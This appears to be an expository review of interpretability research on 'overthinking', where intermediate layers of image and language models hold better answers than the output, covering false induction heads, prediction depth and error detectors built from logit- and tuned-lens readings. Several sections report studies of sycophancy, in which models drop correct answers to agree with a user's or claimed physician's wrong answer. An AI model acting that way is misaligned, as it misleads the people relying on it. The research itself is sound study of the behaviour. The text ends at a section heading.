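Stopping at an earlier layer sometimes gives a better answer than running the whole model, which researchers call overthinking. In the best-supported case, a few attention heads copy wrong answers from the prompt, and disabling them makes the model more accurate. In several other cases that researchers describe in similar terms, the right answer was never the model's top prediction at any layer, so later layers didn't replace it.

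### Overthinking in image classifiers

The term "overthinking" comes from Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, who studied networks that sort images into categories. They attached six small classifiers at intervals through each of four standard network designs, to guess the category from the layers up to that point. In one version of the experiment, they froze the original network and trained only these classifiers. They defined overthinking broadly, to include every image that an internal classifier got right, because the remaining layers were then unnecessary. They called it the destructive effect when a right internal guess turned into a wrong final answer.

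VGG-16, one of the four networks, misclassified 41% of the test images in Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 categories. For 16% of the test images, the network's final answer was wrong but at least one internal classifier had been right. Across all the networks and datasets, this destructive effect accounted for up to half of the errors.

These figures overstate what early stopping could achieve, because the six internal classifiers give six extra chances to be right, and choosing the right guess requires knowing the answer. VGG-16's best single internal classifier scored 59.3%, compared with 58.6% for the full network, and stopping whenever a classifier was confident enough scored 60.4% at best. Confidence didn't help more because, when the classifiers were right but the full network was wrong, they gave the right category an average probability of only about 0.3, compared with 0.6 on the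 other images they classified correctly.

Kaya and colleagues studied a case where the cause was known, using a VGG-16 with a backdoor that made it label any image with a small white square in one corner as a dog. On such images, the fourth internal classifier was right 87% of the time, the fifth 76%, the sixth 38% and the final layer only 12%. Most of the drop in accuracy happened in the last 40% of the computation.

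### Wrong examples in the prompt

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, looked for the destructive effect in language models. Each prompt contained worked examples, such as film reviews labelled "Positive" or "Negative", followed by a new item to classify. In some prompts all the labels were right. In others the researchers made them systematically wrong by swapping the labels if there were two and rotating them if there were more. They tested 11 models with 410 million to 20 billion parameters on 14 text classification datasets. Eight were pretrained models (GPT2-XL, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, Llama2-7B and four sizes of Pythia), and three were instruction-tuned versions of the first three.

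GPT-J's accuracy was 28 points lower with 40 wrongly labeled examples than with 40 correctly labeled ones. On datasets with more than two labels, it increasingly chose the wrong label that the examples implied, so it was following their pattern rather than answering at random.

The researchers then read every layer with the logit lens. They counted a two-label answer as right if the correct label's probability was above its median for the dataset, to offset a model's general preference for one label. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same whether the examples were right or wrong. After what the researchers call a critical layer, accuracy rose with right examples and fell with wrong ones. The critical layer was between layers 13 and 14 in GPT-J on all but two datasets. It was layer 9 in Pythia-6.9B and between layers 13 and 17 in Llama2-7B.

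Halawi and colleagues also ran three of the models after removing either the later layers entirely, only the attention heads in those layers, or only the feed-forward blocks. They made the cut after layer 30 in GPT2-XL, 16 in GPT-J and 32 in GPT-NeoX.

| Model and labels | Full model | No late layers | No late attention | No late feed-forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, wrong labels | 42.0% | 44.6% | 46.1% | 42.9% |
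| GPT-J, wrong labels | 37.4% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 38.0% |
| GPT-NeoX, wrong labels | 45.2% | 46.1% | 44.4% | 44.8% |
| GPT2-XL, right labels | 54.2% | 53.7% | 54.1% | 52.5% |
| GPT-J, right labels | 65.5% | 64.0% | 64.5% | 65.8% |
| GPT-NeoX, right labels | 61.7% | 62.2% | 60.9% | 56.8% |

The effect is large in GPT-J, but in GPT-NeoX it is smaller than the standard error of about 1.5 points. Even in GPT-J, much of the accuracy loss from wrong labels has already occurred by layer 16. Without the later layers, accuracy with wrong labels is still 16 points below accuracy with right labels, which is more than half of the original gap.

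Results also vary among the other models. Llama2-7B did better at layer 19 than at the output on all 14 datasets. In three of the four Pythia models, the early layer the researchers chose beat the output on only 11 of 16 tasks (the 14 datasets plus two toy ones), and chance alone would produce at least 11 wins about one time in ten. With wrong labels, accuracy on the film reviews rose and then fell for ten of 15 prompt formats, so wording also mattered.

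Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment with the tuned lens and also found overthinking in BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The logit lens works poorly on those models, so the replication shows that overthinking isn't limited to models where the logit lens works well.

### Five heads that copy wrong labels

Removing all the layers after layer 16 is the same as applying the logit lens at that layer, so the 47.7% for GPT-J isn't independent evidence for the lens reading. Removing only the late attention heads does test that reading independently, because the late feed-forward blocks still run and the altered model produces its own output. In GPT-J this raised accuracy almost as much as removing whole layers, while removing the feed-forward blocks hardly helped. So the harm in GPT-J comes mainly from late attention, which brings in information from the examples.

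Halawi and colleagues then looked for individual heads that copy wrong labels, which they call false induction heads. (An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copies what came next.) When the new item is "beet", for example, such a head attends to the wrong label "sport" that follows "tomato" and "garlic". Their score for a head $h$ is

$$\mathrm{PM}^h = \sum_{i:\,c(x_i)=c(x)} a^h(x,y_i)\;-\;\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i:\,c(x_i)\neq c(x)} a^h(x,y_i)$$

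where $a^h(x,y_i)$ is the head's attention from the new item $x$ to the label $y_i$ of example $i$, $c$ is the true class, and $K$ is the number of labels. The score is high if the head attends to the labels of examples from the new item's own class and ignores the rest. In the three models shown, high scores began to appear around the critical layers.

The researchers disabled the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of its heads. On average over the 14 datasets, this closed 38.9% of the gap between accuracy with wrong labels and accuracy with right labels, and lowered accuracy with right labels by only 1.3 points. Disabling five random heads barely helped. The researchers had picked the heads using only a toy task with vegetables, sports and animals, so the heads evidently have a similar effect on other tasks. On the toy task, the five heads raised the wrong label's logit by 6.5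 more than the right label's, compared with an average of −0.04 for random sets.

The researchers removed specific components, let the rest of the model run, and saw better answers at the output. This is much stronger evidence than a plot of intermediate predictions, which can show the right label losing its lead but not why. A real correction has to pass the same kind of test.

Disabling the five heads left about 60% of the gap, so they explain only part of it. When only half of the example labels were wrong, disabling the heads closed 15% of the gap on average, and on one hate-speech dataset the gap grew slightly. Halawi and colleagues point out that setting a head's output to zero can give later layers inputs they never normally receive, so replacing the output with its average might work better.

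### Did GPT-J have the right answer, or follow the examples?

GPT-J's final answer may be wrong only by the dataset's standard. Forty reviews with swapped labels define a task in which "Negative" is the label for praise, so a model that answers "Negative" to a glowing review has done that task correctly. On this view, early layers rely on the usual meaning of the labels, and later layers apply the rule in the examples. Halawi and colleagues started from a different conjecture, that the model computes the right answer internally but imitates the wrong one.

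To test whether the model merely learns a new labelling, the researchers replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B". Accuracy still fell in the late layers, but stopping early no longer gave better-than-chance accuracy. They conclude that it matters whether the labels are true. However, the same result would be expected if the model were merely learning a new labelling. "A" has no usual meaning for a film review, so the early layers have no basis for choosing a label until they use the examples.

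Prompts with random labels are more informative because they contain no rule to follow, so the best response is to ignore the examples. GPT-J's accuracy still dropped by 15 points on these prompts, and stopping at an earlier layer again helped. So at least some of the late copying happens even when the examples don't define a consistent task.

The same kind of copying can be useful. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) warns that disabling false induction heads, or the related heads it studies, may damage a model's abilities, because these heads help it solve ciphers and add in base 8. In those tasks the user wants the model to ignore the usual meaning of symbols. In an example from Halawi and colleagues, an inexperienced programmer consistently uses the wrong method name but would presumably prefer the right one. The heads can do the same thing in both cases, and whether the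 copying counts as an error depends on what the user wants.

Neither account explains why stopping at the critical layer also improved accuracy on most datasets when the labels were correct. Halawi and colleagues suggest that training a model to predict text may not prepare it perfectly for classification. But the average gains from cutting layers were small or negative with correct labels, so this effect matters much less than the one with wrong labels.

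### Counting letters

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* argues that models also lose right answers on a task with no misleading examples. It tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 (3B and 7B), Gemma-2 (2B and 9B), LLaMA-3.2-3B and LLaMA-3.1-8B. The models completed sentences such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct count was one, two or three equally often, and most models scored close to 33%, the accuracy expected from random guessing. The base Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered "1", while the LLaMA models spread their answers almost evenly.

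Linear probes decoded the correct count from the hidden state at the word's last token with more than 80% accuracy at most layers, even for words absent from the probes' training data. They also decoded it when the model then answered wrongly. At the end of the prompt, where the model answers, probe accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B stayed below 80%. Some of the information had apparently not reached that position in a form a linear probe could decode.

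To find where the right answer was lost, the researchers used the logit lens to track the probability of the model's eventual wrong answer minus that of the right one. In Qwen2.5-3B, this difference grew by about 4 percentage points in the second-to-last feed-forward block, 9 in the last layer's attention heads and 8 in its feed-forward block. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, nearly all of the growth came from the last feed-forward block, which added 7.5 points, while the last attention heads added only 0.2. The researchers interpret this growth as suppression of the right answer.

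But the difference can grow even while the right answer becomes more likely. Suppose the correct count is two, and a layer gives "1" a probability of 2% and "2" a probability of 1%, with the rest on words that aren't numbers. If the next layer gives "1" 50% and "2" 35%, the difference rises from 1 percentage point to 15, even though the right answer has gained 34. The final layers may just be moving probability from other words to numbers. The researchers also included only prompts that the model got wrong, so the difference had to end up positive.

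Their patching experiments give limited support. Copying activations from a correctly answered prompt usually restores some preference for that prompt's answer, but copying those of one late attention head in Qwen2.5-3B weakened that preference by 10% to 15%. The main experiments don't remove the suspected components and check whether counting improves, as Halawi and colleagues did with false induction heads. There is good evidence that the models encode the count, but not that late layers override an answer the models would otherwise have given.

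### When a user states a wrong answer

Models often agree with users who are wrong, a tendency known as sycophancy. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, put a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B" before MMLU questions, always naming a wrong option. Seven models of similar size agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the logit lens showed no strong preference in the early layers. Around layers 16 to 19, the predictions began to favor the right answer if the user had given no opinion, or the user's wrong answer if they had given one.

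Wang and colleagues describe this as an override of learned knowledge, but they also report that the right answer never gained a strong lead when the opinion was present. To test for a cause, they swapped hidden states between prompts with and without the opinion, and agreement changed accordingly. In Llama, they made the swap at layer 32, the end of the network, where copying the state is practically the same as copying the answer. So the experiment doesn't show where the opinion takes effect.

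Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, placed a wrong hint after medical questions and attributed it to people with different levels of training. On questions that the models otherwise got right, a hint from a board-certified physician cut accuracy to 15% in Llama-3.1-8B, 29% in Qwen3-8B and 34% in Gemma-2-9B. The hinted answer permanently overtook the right one at layers 17, 29 and 28, respectively. The same hint from a first-year medical student had much less effect. Wang and colleagues, however, found that a user's claimed expertise changed agreement by at most 4.4 points. In that study, users stated their expertise in the first person before the question, which may explain the difference.

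Joswin and colleagues claim that the physician's hint erases the right answer. They trained probes to find the correct letter in prompts without hints, then tested them on prompts where a hint had changed the model's answer. In Gemma-2-9B, the probes' accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. However, a probe trained this way can succeed by detecting the letter the model is about to output, in which case it would give the hinted letter even if the right answer remained elsewhere in the hidden state. Probes trained on prompts with hints would be a better test. One of the paper's examples counts against erasure. When Gemma was asked to reason step by step about a patient with diabetes, it derived the correct lab values despite the hint, then chose an option that contradicted them.

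In another experiment, they subtracted each question's hidden state without the hint from its state with the hint, and added the difference to the state without the hint. This changed 63% to 82% of the answers to the hinted one, while the average difference over all questions had almost no effect. They conclude that the signal is specific to each question. But adding a question's own difference simply recreates the hinted state:

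$$h_{\text{plain}} + (h_{\text{hint}} - h_{\text{plain}}) = h_{\text{hint}}$$

The average mixes hints for A, B, C and D, whose effects would largely cancel out even if every hint for B worked the same way. The experiment does show that by this layer, the state at the last position carries most of the hint's effect.

### The opinion arrives before the answer

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the user's opinion starts to have an effect several layers before the logit lens shows any preference. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) used science questions that the model answered correctly without a user's opinion in the prompt but wrongly with one. The lens gave each of the four options a probability of about 25% until layer 16. The researchers also copied the last position's hidden state from the prompt without the opinion into the prompt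 with it, one layer at a time. Copying began to restore the right answer at about layer 12, so the opinion had started to reach that position by then.

The control experiment swapped the letters of two options, which changed the correct letter, but added no opinion. Copying states between these prompts before layer 17 had almost no effect. The model therefore picks its answer in layer 17 and later, after the opinion has arrived.

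A few early attention heads carry the opinion. Replacing the outputs of four of them with their outputs from the prompt without the opinion cut agreement with the user from 100% to 13.5% on these questions. Disabling a single head raised accuracy under pressure by up to 44 points and lowered ordinary accuracy by at most 6. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the opinion was spread over more heads. In all three models, the opinion biased the choice of answer before the right one had formed at the last position, so "override" is a poor description.

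When Chen and colleagues transplanted the opinion heads' outputs into unrelated questions, these affected the original wrong answer only about a fifth as much as outputs from the heads that retrieve answers. The opinion heads seem to carry mainly a pointer to the user's choice, which later heads look up in the prompt. They were already active in the base model, but the ten strongest had more than twice the effect after instruction tuning, while the retrieval heads hardly changed. This fits the idea that training a model to follow users also makes it give more weight to their mistakes.

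Persuasive passages seem to work in a similar way. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) found that a few middle-layer heads in Llama-3, Qwen-3, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3 largely determine which option the model picks. The most important one in Llama-3, head 24 in layer 17, copies whichever option it attends to, and a persuasive passage shifts its attention from the right option to the wrong one.

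*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) argues instead that sycophantic models detect that a claim is false and then agree with it. Disabling a set of heads in Gemma-2-2B raised agreement with false claims from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging facts stayed at about 70%. These heads help the model disagree. But the result doesn't show that the heads detected the error and later layers overrode them in the 28% of cases where the intact model agreed.

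Pandey also used the logit lens to compare prompts on which the model resisted the user with prompts on which it gave in. The difference between the two groups peaked late in the network and then shrank in Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, but not in Llama-3.1-70B. Pandey takes the shrinking as a sign of late override. It could equally mean that the right answer's lead became smaller on the prompts where the model resisted.

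A bare "Are you sure?" comes closer to a real replacement, because the model has already given the right answer in its previous turn. Chen and colleagues found that only four of the ten most influential early heads in Llama were the same as when the user stated an opinion. Several of the others encoded the original right answer after the user's challenge, yet restoring their earlier outputs moved the model back towards that answer. The researchers infer that these heads suppress the right answer, much as L10H7 in GPT-2 Small suppresses repeated words, but they didn't directly measure whether the heads lower its logit. They left Gemma out because it changed its answer on too few questions.

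## Does a model settle on its answer later when it is wrong?

In the most direct comparison, which covers five language models, wrong answers usually settled at a later layer than right ones, but the difference was so small that the layer hardly helps to judge whether a single answer is wrong. A larger difference would give researchers a warning sign they could use without knowing the correct answer.

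### Prediction depth

Prediction depth is the earliest layer from which the top intermediate prediction stays the same through the final layer. In the six-layer example, layers 2 and 3 rank A first and layers 4 to 6 rank C first, so the depth is 4, whether or not C is correct. The depth also doesn't depend on how far ahead the top prediction is. If layer 5 had ranked A slightly ahead of C and layer 6 had switched back to C, the depth would be 6.

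*Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) introduced this measure, called prediction depth, for image classifiers. After each layer, the 30 training images whose hidden states are most similar to a given image's state vote on its category. The image's prediction depth is the first layer at which the winning category matches the network's final answer and keeps matching it at every later layer.

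Predictions that settled early were more likely to be right on all four datasets. Baldock and colleagues also trained 250 copies of a network on different random parts of the data, and the copies' predictions matched most often on images where the prediction settled early. But the copies could give the same wrong answer. For one group of images, the prediction settled early on a category that was nearly always wrong. This group included birds in flight against a blue background, which resemble aeroplanes.

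Prediction depth may partly duplicate information already in the output. In VGG-16, images whose predictions settled late had much smaller gaps between the top two logits at the output (depth had a correlation of −0.70 with the logarithm of the gap). When two categories are nearly tied, a small update from a late layer can swap them, so we'd expect these predictions to settle late. A link between depth and errors therefore doesn't show that depth provides information beyond the model's final confidence.

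Belrose and colleagues applied the measure to Pythia 12B, whose developers saved 143 evenly spaced checkpoints during training. For each multiple-choice question, they found the training step after which the model's answer stopped changing and compared it with the tuned lens's prediction depth in the finished model. The rank correlation was positive on all 11 tasks they list, from 0.16 to 0.66, so answers that stopped changing later in training tended to settle in later layers. With the logit lens, the correlation was lower on eight of the tasks and negative on two.

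These correlations don't show that late answers are wrong. On LogiQA, a set of four-option logic questions, Pythia 12B got 21% right, no better than guessing, yet the correlation was 0.50.

Harder tasks can also delay the right answer. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) tracked sums in a model whose last layer is layer 44. The right result settled as the top prediction around layers 32 to 34 for small additions, but appeared only around layers 35 to 40 for large ones. This doesn't necessarily mean that the model did more work on the large additions, since Csordás and colleagues found that the influential layers were at about the same depth for easy and hard problems.

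Kongmanee (2025), in *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers*, counted the layers in GPT-2 between the first one that ranks the correct answer at the top and the one where the model settles on it. In the six-layer example this gap is zero, because C stays at the top once there. Kongmanee gave GPT-2 three or five documents, one of which contained the answer. The gap was widest when that document was in the middle, which is also where GPT-2 was least accurate. The right answer was therefore less stable in the conditions that produced more mistakes. But the gap is defined only for answers that end up right, so it can't be used to test whether wrong ones settle later.

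### What happens after the top token settles

Researchers also use the term "saturation" for the point at which the top token stops changing, a usage that goes back to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022). In *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) studied what a model does in the layers after that point. They applied the logit lens to GPT2-XL on 60,000 tokens of news text and found that the top-ranked token settles first, then the second, and so on down to the fifth.

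They propose that the model works on one rank at a time and switches internally when it finishes each one. To test this, they took two positions in the same text where GPT2-XL predicted "artist", one settling at layer 25 and the other at layer 40. Copying the early position's state into the late one made the prediction settle at layer 26. But the copied state already ranked "artist" first, so the result would be the same if later layers simply kept the top-ranked token in place.

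The ranks also settled in order, down to the fourth, in a GPT2-XL with random weights, which can't have learned to work through them. The order may arise simply because the top token can trade places only with tokens below it, while the second can trade with tokens on either side. If every layer shuffled the scores a little, the top place would tend to settle first.

In one of their tests, tokens that settled early were right more often. When GPT2-XL's top token was wrong, its second-ranked token was right 32% of the time if it had settled at least seven layers before the end, and 17% of the time if it settled only at the last layer. The comparison doesn't control for the second-ranked token's final probability, so the tokens that settled early may just have been more probable.

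### Right and wrong answers in five models

Kim and colleagues used the tuned lens on five models and 11 datasets, and found that the average probability of the final answer rose at similar layers for right and wrong answers. They wanted to know whether uncertainty changes how models arrive at an answer, and treated wrong answers as the uncertain ones.

After the rise, the curve for wrong answers stayed lower, which means that models are less confident when they are wrong. This difference is still present at the output, so it can be seen without a lens. Prediction depths also peaked at similar layers in both groups. Kim and colleagues conclude that models settle on an answer at certain layers largely regardless of uncertainty.

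They also calculated the correlation between prediction depth and being wrong for each model and dataset. A positive correlation means that wrong answers settle later. According to their text, 97% of the correlations are positive and 80% are below 0.300. But in their published table, 81 of the 85 correlations (95%) are positive and 58 (68%) are below 0.300. The table has 85 correlations because some datasets appear in several versions.

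| Model | Average correlation | Lowest | Highest | Negative (of 17) | Above 0.300 (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0 | 8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0 | 5 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.16 | −0.05 | 0.41 | 1 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.25 | −0.17 | 0.48 | 1 | 5 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 0.25 | −0.08 | 0.46 | 2 | 8 |

The 85 correlations average 0.23, and 79 of the 81 positive ones are statistically significant. Wrong answers settle later in most cases, but the average curves are too coarse to show it. So the claim in the paper's abstract that uncertainty does not seem to affect these dynamics is too strong.

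Three of the four negative values come from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. With only two options, an early layer that favours one of them by default will often match the final answer by chance, which makes the measured depth far too low. This may have added a lot of noise to the BoolQ results.

The lenses may also have affected the results. For both Llama models and Vicuna, Kim and colleagues used the tuned lenses that Belrose and colleagues had released. Riccio and Maturo (2026) point out in *The Depth of a Prediction* that a November 2025 revision of the tuned-lens paper describes the released lenses as severely undertrained. Better lenses would probably change some of the depths, and the correlations could rise or fall.

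Kim and colleagues also found that the better a model did on a dataset, the later it settled on wrong answers relative to right ones. This trend was significant in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, borderline in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and absent in the two larger models. The researchers suggest that more competent models may learn to adapt their processing to uncertainty.

Lucky guesses could produce the same trend. Suppose a model knows a share $k$ of the answers on a four-option dataset and guesses the rest, and guesses settle $\delta$ layers later than known answers. All the wrong answers are guesses, but so are some of the right ones, and the average difference between wrong and right answers is

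$$\delta \cdot \frac{k}{k + (1-k)/4}$$

If the model knows 20% of the answers in one dataset, half of its right answers are guesses and the measured difference is only $0.5\,\delta$. If it knows 80% in another, the difference is $0.94\,\delta$. The measured difference nearly doubles even though the model handles known answers and guesses the same way on both datasets.

### What a correlation means for one answer

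To see what these correlations are worth for judging a single answer, we can convert them to AUROC. Suppose there are as many wrong answers as right ones, and the depths in both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread. Let $r$ be the correlation and $d$ the gap between the two average depths, in standard deviations. The difference in depth between a random wrong answer and a random right one then has mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$, so

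$$d = \frac{2r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}, \qquad \mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$.

A correlation of 0.2 gives an AUROC of about 0.61, which means that a randomly chosen wrong answer will have settled later than a randomly chosen right one 61% of the time. If we labeled every answer that settled later than average as wrong and the rest as right, 58% of the labels would be correct, compared with 50% for random guessing. A correlation of 0.3 gives an AUROC of about 0.67 and 62% correct labels. Even the highest correlation in the table, 0.48, gives an AUROC of only 0.78 and 71% correct labels.

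These figures are approximate because depths are whole numbers that cluster at a few layers. Having unequal numbers of right and wrong answers affects the figures more. If only 10% of the answers are wrong, a correlation of 0.2 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.68, so the correlations understate the difference between right and wrong answers on datasets where the models make few mistakes. Even so, prediction depth would be a poor way to pick out errors in most of the 85 cases.

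Late settling can even be a good sign in long written solutions. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1-70B were usually more accurate when a larger share of a response's tokens settled late. However, this measure covers every token of the response, not just the answer.

### Errors on facts that the model knows

Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, found much clearer differences between right and wrong outputs. To study errors that didn't come from missing knowledge, they asked Llama2-7B-chat about each fact in several ways and selected facts that it got right with one wording and wrong with another. For instance, it correctly completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of", but when given "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is",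 it answered that this was not clear.

Under the tuned lens, the probability of right answers was near zero at first and rose steeply around layer 20 of 32. Wrong outputs already had some probability in the early layers, and it never rose as steeply. Under the logit lens, the same wrong outputs became visible only in the last two layers, later than right ones.

The wording of the prompts could explain much of this. "Not" is common after "It is" in any text, so its frequency alone would give it some probability in the tuned lens's early readings, though not in the logit lens's. The next word after "In the field of" is almost always the name of a field. So the two curves in each pair differ in their prompts as well as in whether the output is right. The example may be fairly typical, since only about half of the roughly 200 errors that Jiang and colleagues sorted by hand named a wrong entity.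 The rest were expressions of uncertainty or irrelevant text.

Their counts of how often the known answer ranked first are harder to explain away. For each type of fact, they chose the layer, excluding the output, at which the known answer most often ranked first under the logit lens. On average, it ranked first at that layer in 78% of runs that ended right and 31% of runs that ended wrong. In most of the runs that ended wrong, the known answer probably never ranked first at any layer, but in some it did and later layers lowered its rank.

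### Does the kind of error explain the disagreement?

A model can get a fact wrong even when its parameters contain the answer. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) distinguish these errors from those that occur because the model lacks the answer, and find that they are common across models and datasets. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (2024) finds a similar split inside Llama-2, Pythia and GPT-J. In some errors, the early and middle feed-forward blocks retrieve little information about the right answer, while in others they retrieve plenty but attention in later layers fails to select it.

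Kim and colleagues didn't separate these groups, and models could well settle on different kinds of wrong answer at different depths. A model with a firm misconception should settle on it as early as on a fact, like the networks that took birds for aeroplanes, while a model whose probability is split between two answers should settle late. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) suggests that such splits aren't rare. It tested 18 models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. In 16% to 47% of the instruction-tuned models' factual errors, the right answer still had at least a fifth of the probability when the model committed to a wrong one, and the percentage of such errors rose with model size.

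Missing information can also produce early errors. In the caption runs of *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?*, the caption left out the decisive detail. The wrong concept took over at a median of 12% of the network's depth in these runs, roughly where right answers first emerged in other runs.

The kind of error probably matters, but it isn't needed to explain why the two studies disagree. Kim and colleagues used the same question format for right and wrong answers and looked only at the answer letters, so a generic word such as "not" could never appear in their curves. Jiang and colleagues changed the wording and looked at the whole vocabulary. To test whether the kind of error matters, someone would have to take wrong answers to the same multiple-choice questions, sort them by whether the model gets the fact right when the question is worded differently, and use the same lens to compare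 the depths at which the model settles on each group of answers.

### What the averages hide

Right and wrong answers can settle differently even when the correlation between settling depth and correctness is near zero. Suppose all right answers settle at layer 20, while half of the wrong ones settle at layer 16 and half at layer 24. The average depth is 20 in both groups and the correlation is zero, yet the depth identifies every error. Kim and colleagues' curves are evidence against such an extreme case, because the average for wrong answers would rise in two separate steps. A smaller mixture of early and late errors could still go unnoticed.

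The lower curve for wrong answers is ambiguous in the same way. If it levels off at 60%, the model may have given about 60% to every wrong answer, or 90% to half of them and 30% to the rest. In the second case, the model would look as confident in half of its wrong answers as in its right ones.

On ordinary text, the layer at which a prediction first becomes correct varies a great deal from token to token. *Darkness Visible* recorded the layer at which a tuned lens first ranked the correct next token at the top in a 12-layer model. No single layer was the first for more than about 6% of tokens, and 53% were not predicted correctly at any layer. The other 47% were predicted correctly at some layer, but only 39% were correct at the output, so about 8% went from a right prediction to a wrong one.

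Prediction depth also ignores everything before the last change, so a prediction that wavers throughout can have the same depth as one that makes a single late switch. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) studied transformers that make predictions from tables of data and found that more than a quarter of predictions did not settle on a class early and keep it. Some reached their final class, left it and came back, while others switched several times.

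The direction of a change can matter more than its timing. *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong* (2026) tested models that take both images and text, using prompts in which the two conflict. The models' predictions shifted abruptly at similar depths for wrong answers and for answers to prompts without a conflict. But 85% of the wrong answers shifted towards the text, whereas 89% of the right answers to conflicting prompts shifted towards the image or held steady. Part of this difference is true by definition, since a model that wrongly follows the text must have shifted towards it at some point.

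Riccio and Maturo's experiments suggest that a single layer number can miss useful information, though they tested predictions of human reading times, not model errors. They used ten GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models to predict how long people spend on each word. Once they had accounted for the final layer's predictions, prediction depth didn't help. They got a small improvement from a measure based on the whole curve, which averages the depths at which the actual word's log-probability changes and gives more weight to larger changes. The improvement was about 2% of what the final layer's log-probabilities contributed, and it varied between collections of text.

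## Can layer readings tell right answers from wrong ones?

A classifier that uses the readings from every layer can separate right answers from wrong ones moderately well, usually with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.85. Prediction depth alone does much worse. But the final layer's probabilities, which can be read without a lens, seem to hold much of the same information, and few studies measure how much the earlier layers add.

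### How a detector is built

The six-layer model from the earlier example ends up answering C. At each layer, a researcher records the entropy over the options and the probability of C, which go from 2.00 bits and 25% at layer 1 to 0.89 bits and 83% at layer 6. Because C is the model's own answer, the researcher can calculate these twelve numbers, called features, without knowing the correct answer. The researcher collects the same features for a few thousand questions, marks each answer as right or wrong, and trains a classifier to predict the mark from the features. The researcher then tests the classifier on new questions.

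Labels for training a detector can come from a dataset's reference answers, a language model acting as judge, or the scores of another uncertainty measure, according to the survey *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026). In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained detectors for Qwen-3-8B with three kinds of automatic label, and the labels from a language-model judge gave the highest AUROC. Labels based on word overlap can mark a correct paraphrase as wrong. The detectors were already useful with 128 to 256 labelled answers, and more examples helped only modestly.

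### Six models on trivia and exam questions

Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, built detectors from lens readings for six chat models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. The models answered trivia questions (TriviaQA) in a word or phrase and MMLU questions with a single letter. For each layer and each position in the answer, the researchers computed four kinds of feature:

- the entropy of the intermediate prediction
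- the rank of the token that the model went on to generate
- the negative log-probability of that token
- whether the token was in the smallest set of top tokens covering 50%, 90%, 95% or 99% of the probability

They gave all the features to a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each apply a series of tests, such as whether the entropy at layer 20 is below 3 bits. The score is the share of trees that classify the answer as right. For comparison, they trained random forests on raw hidden states and asked the models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after answering. The results below are AUROCs.

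| | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B | LLaMA 2 7B | LLaMA 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | LLaMA 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, logit lens | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| TriviaQA, tuned lens | – | – | 0.83 | 0.78 | – | 0.85 |
| TriviaQA, hidden states | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| TriviaQA, stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| MMLU, logit lens | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
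| MMLU, tuned lens | – | – | 0.76 | 0.77 | – | 0.75 |
| MMLU, hidden states | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| MMLU, stated confidence | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

The gains in accuracy vary a lot. For Qwen 2.5 7B on TriviaQA, the logit-lens detector gave the correct verdict on 75% of the answers, compared with 57% for always giving the more common verdict. For Gemma 2 9B, the figures were 77% and 74%.

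The tuned lens did slightly worse than the logit lens in every case. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because its affine map only rescales and shifts the hidden states, which adds no information about correctness. Another possible reason is that the tuned lenses were severely undertrained. The researchers used publicly released ones, so they had them only for the three LLaMA models. Their formulas for both lenses also leave out the final normalisation. A detector can tolerate consistently wrong readings because it learns what each number usually means for that model. So a lens can be good enough for detection and still be misleading about what the model is predicting at a given layer.

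### Why overlapping curves can still be useful

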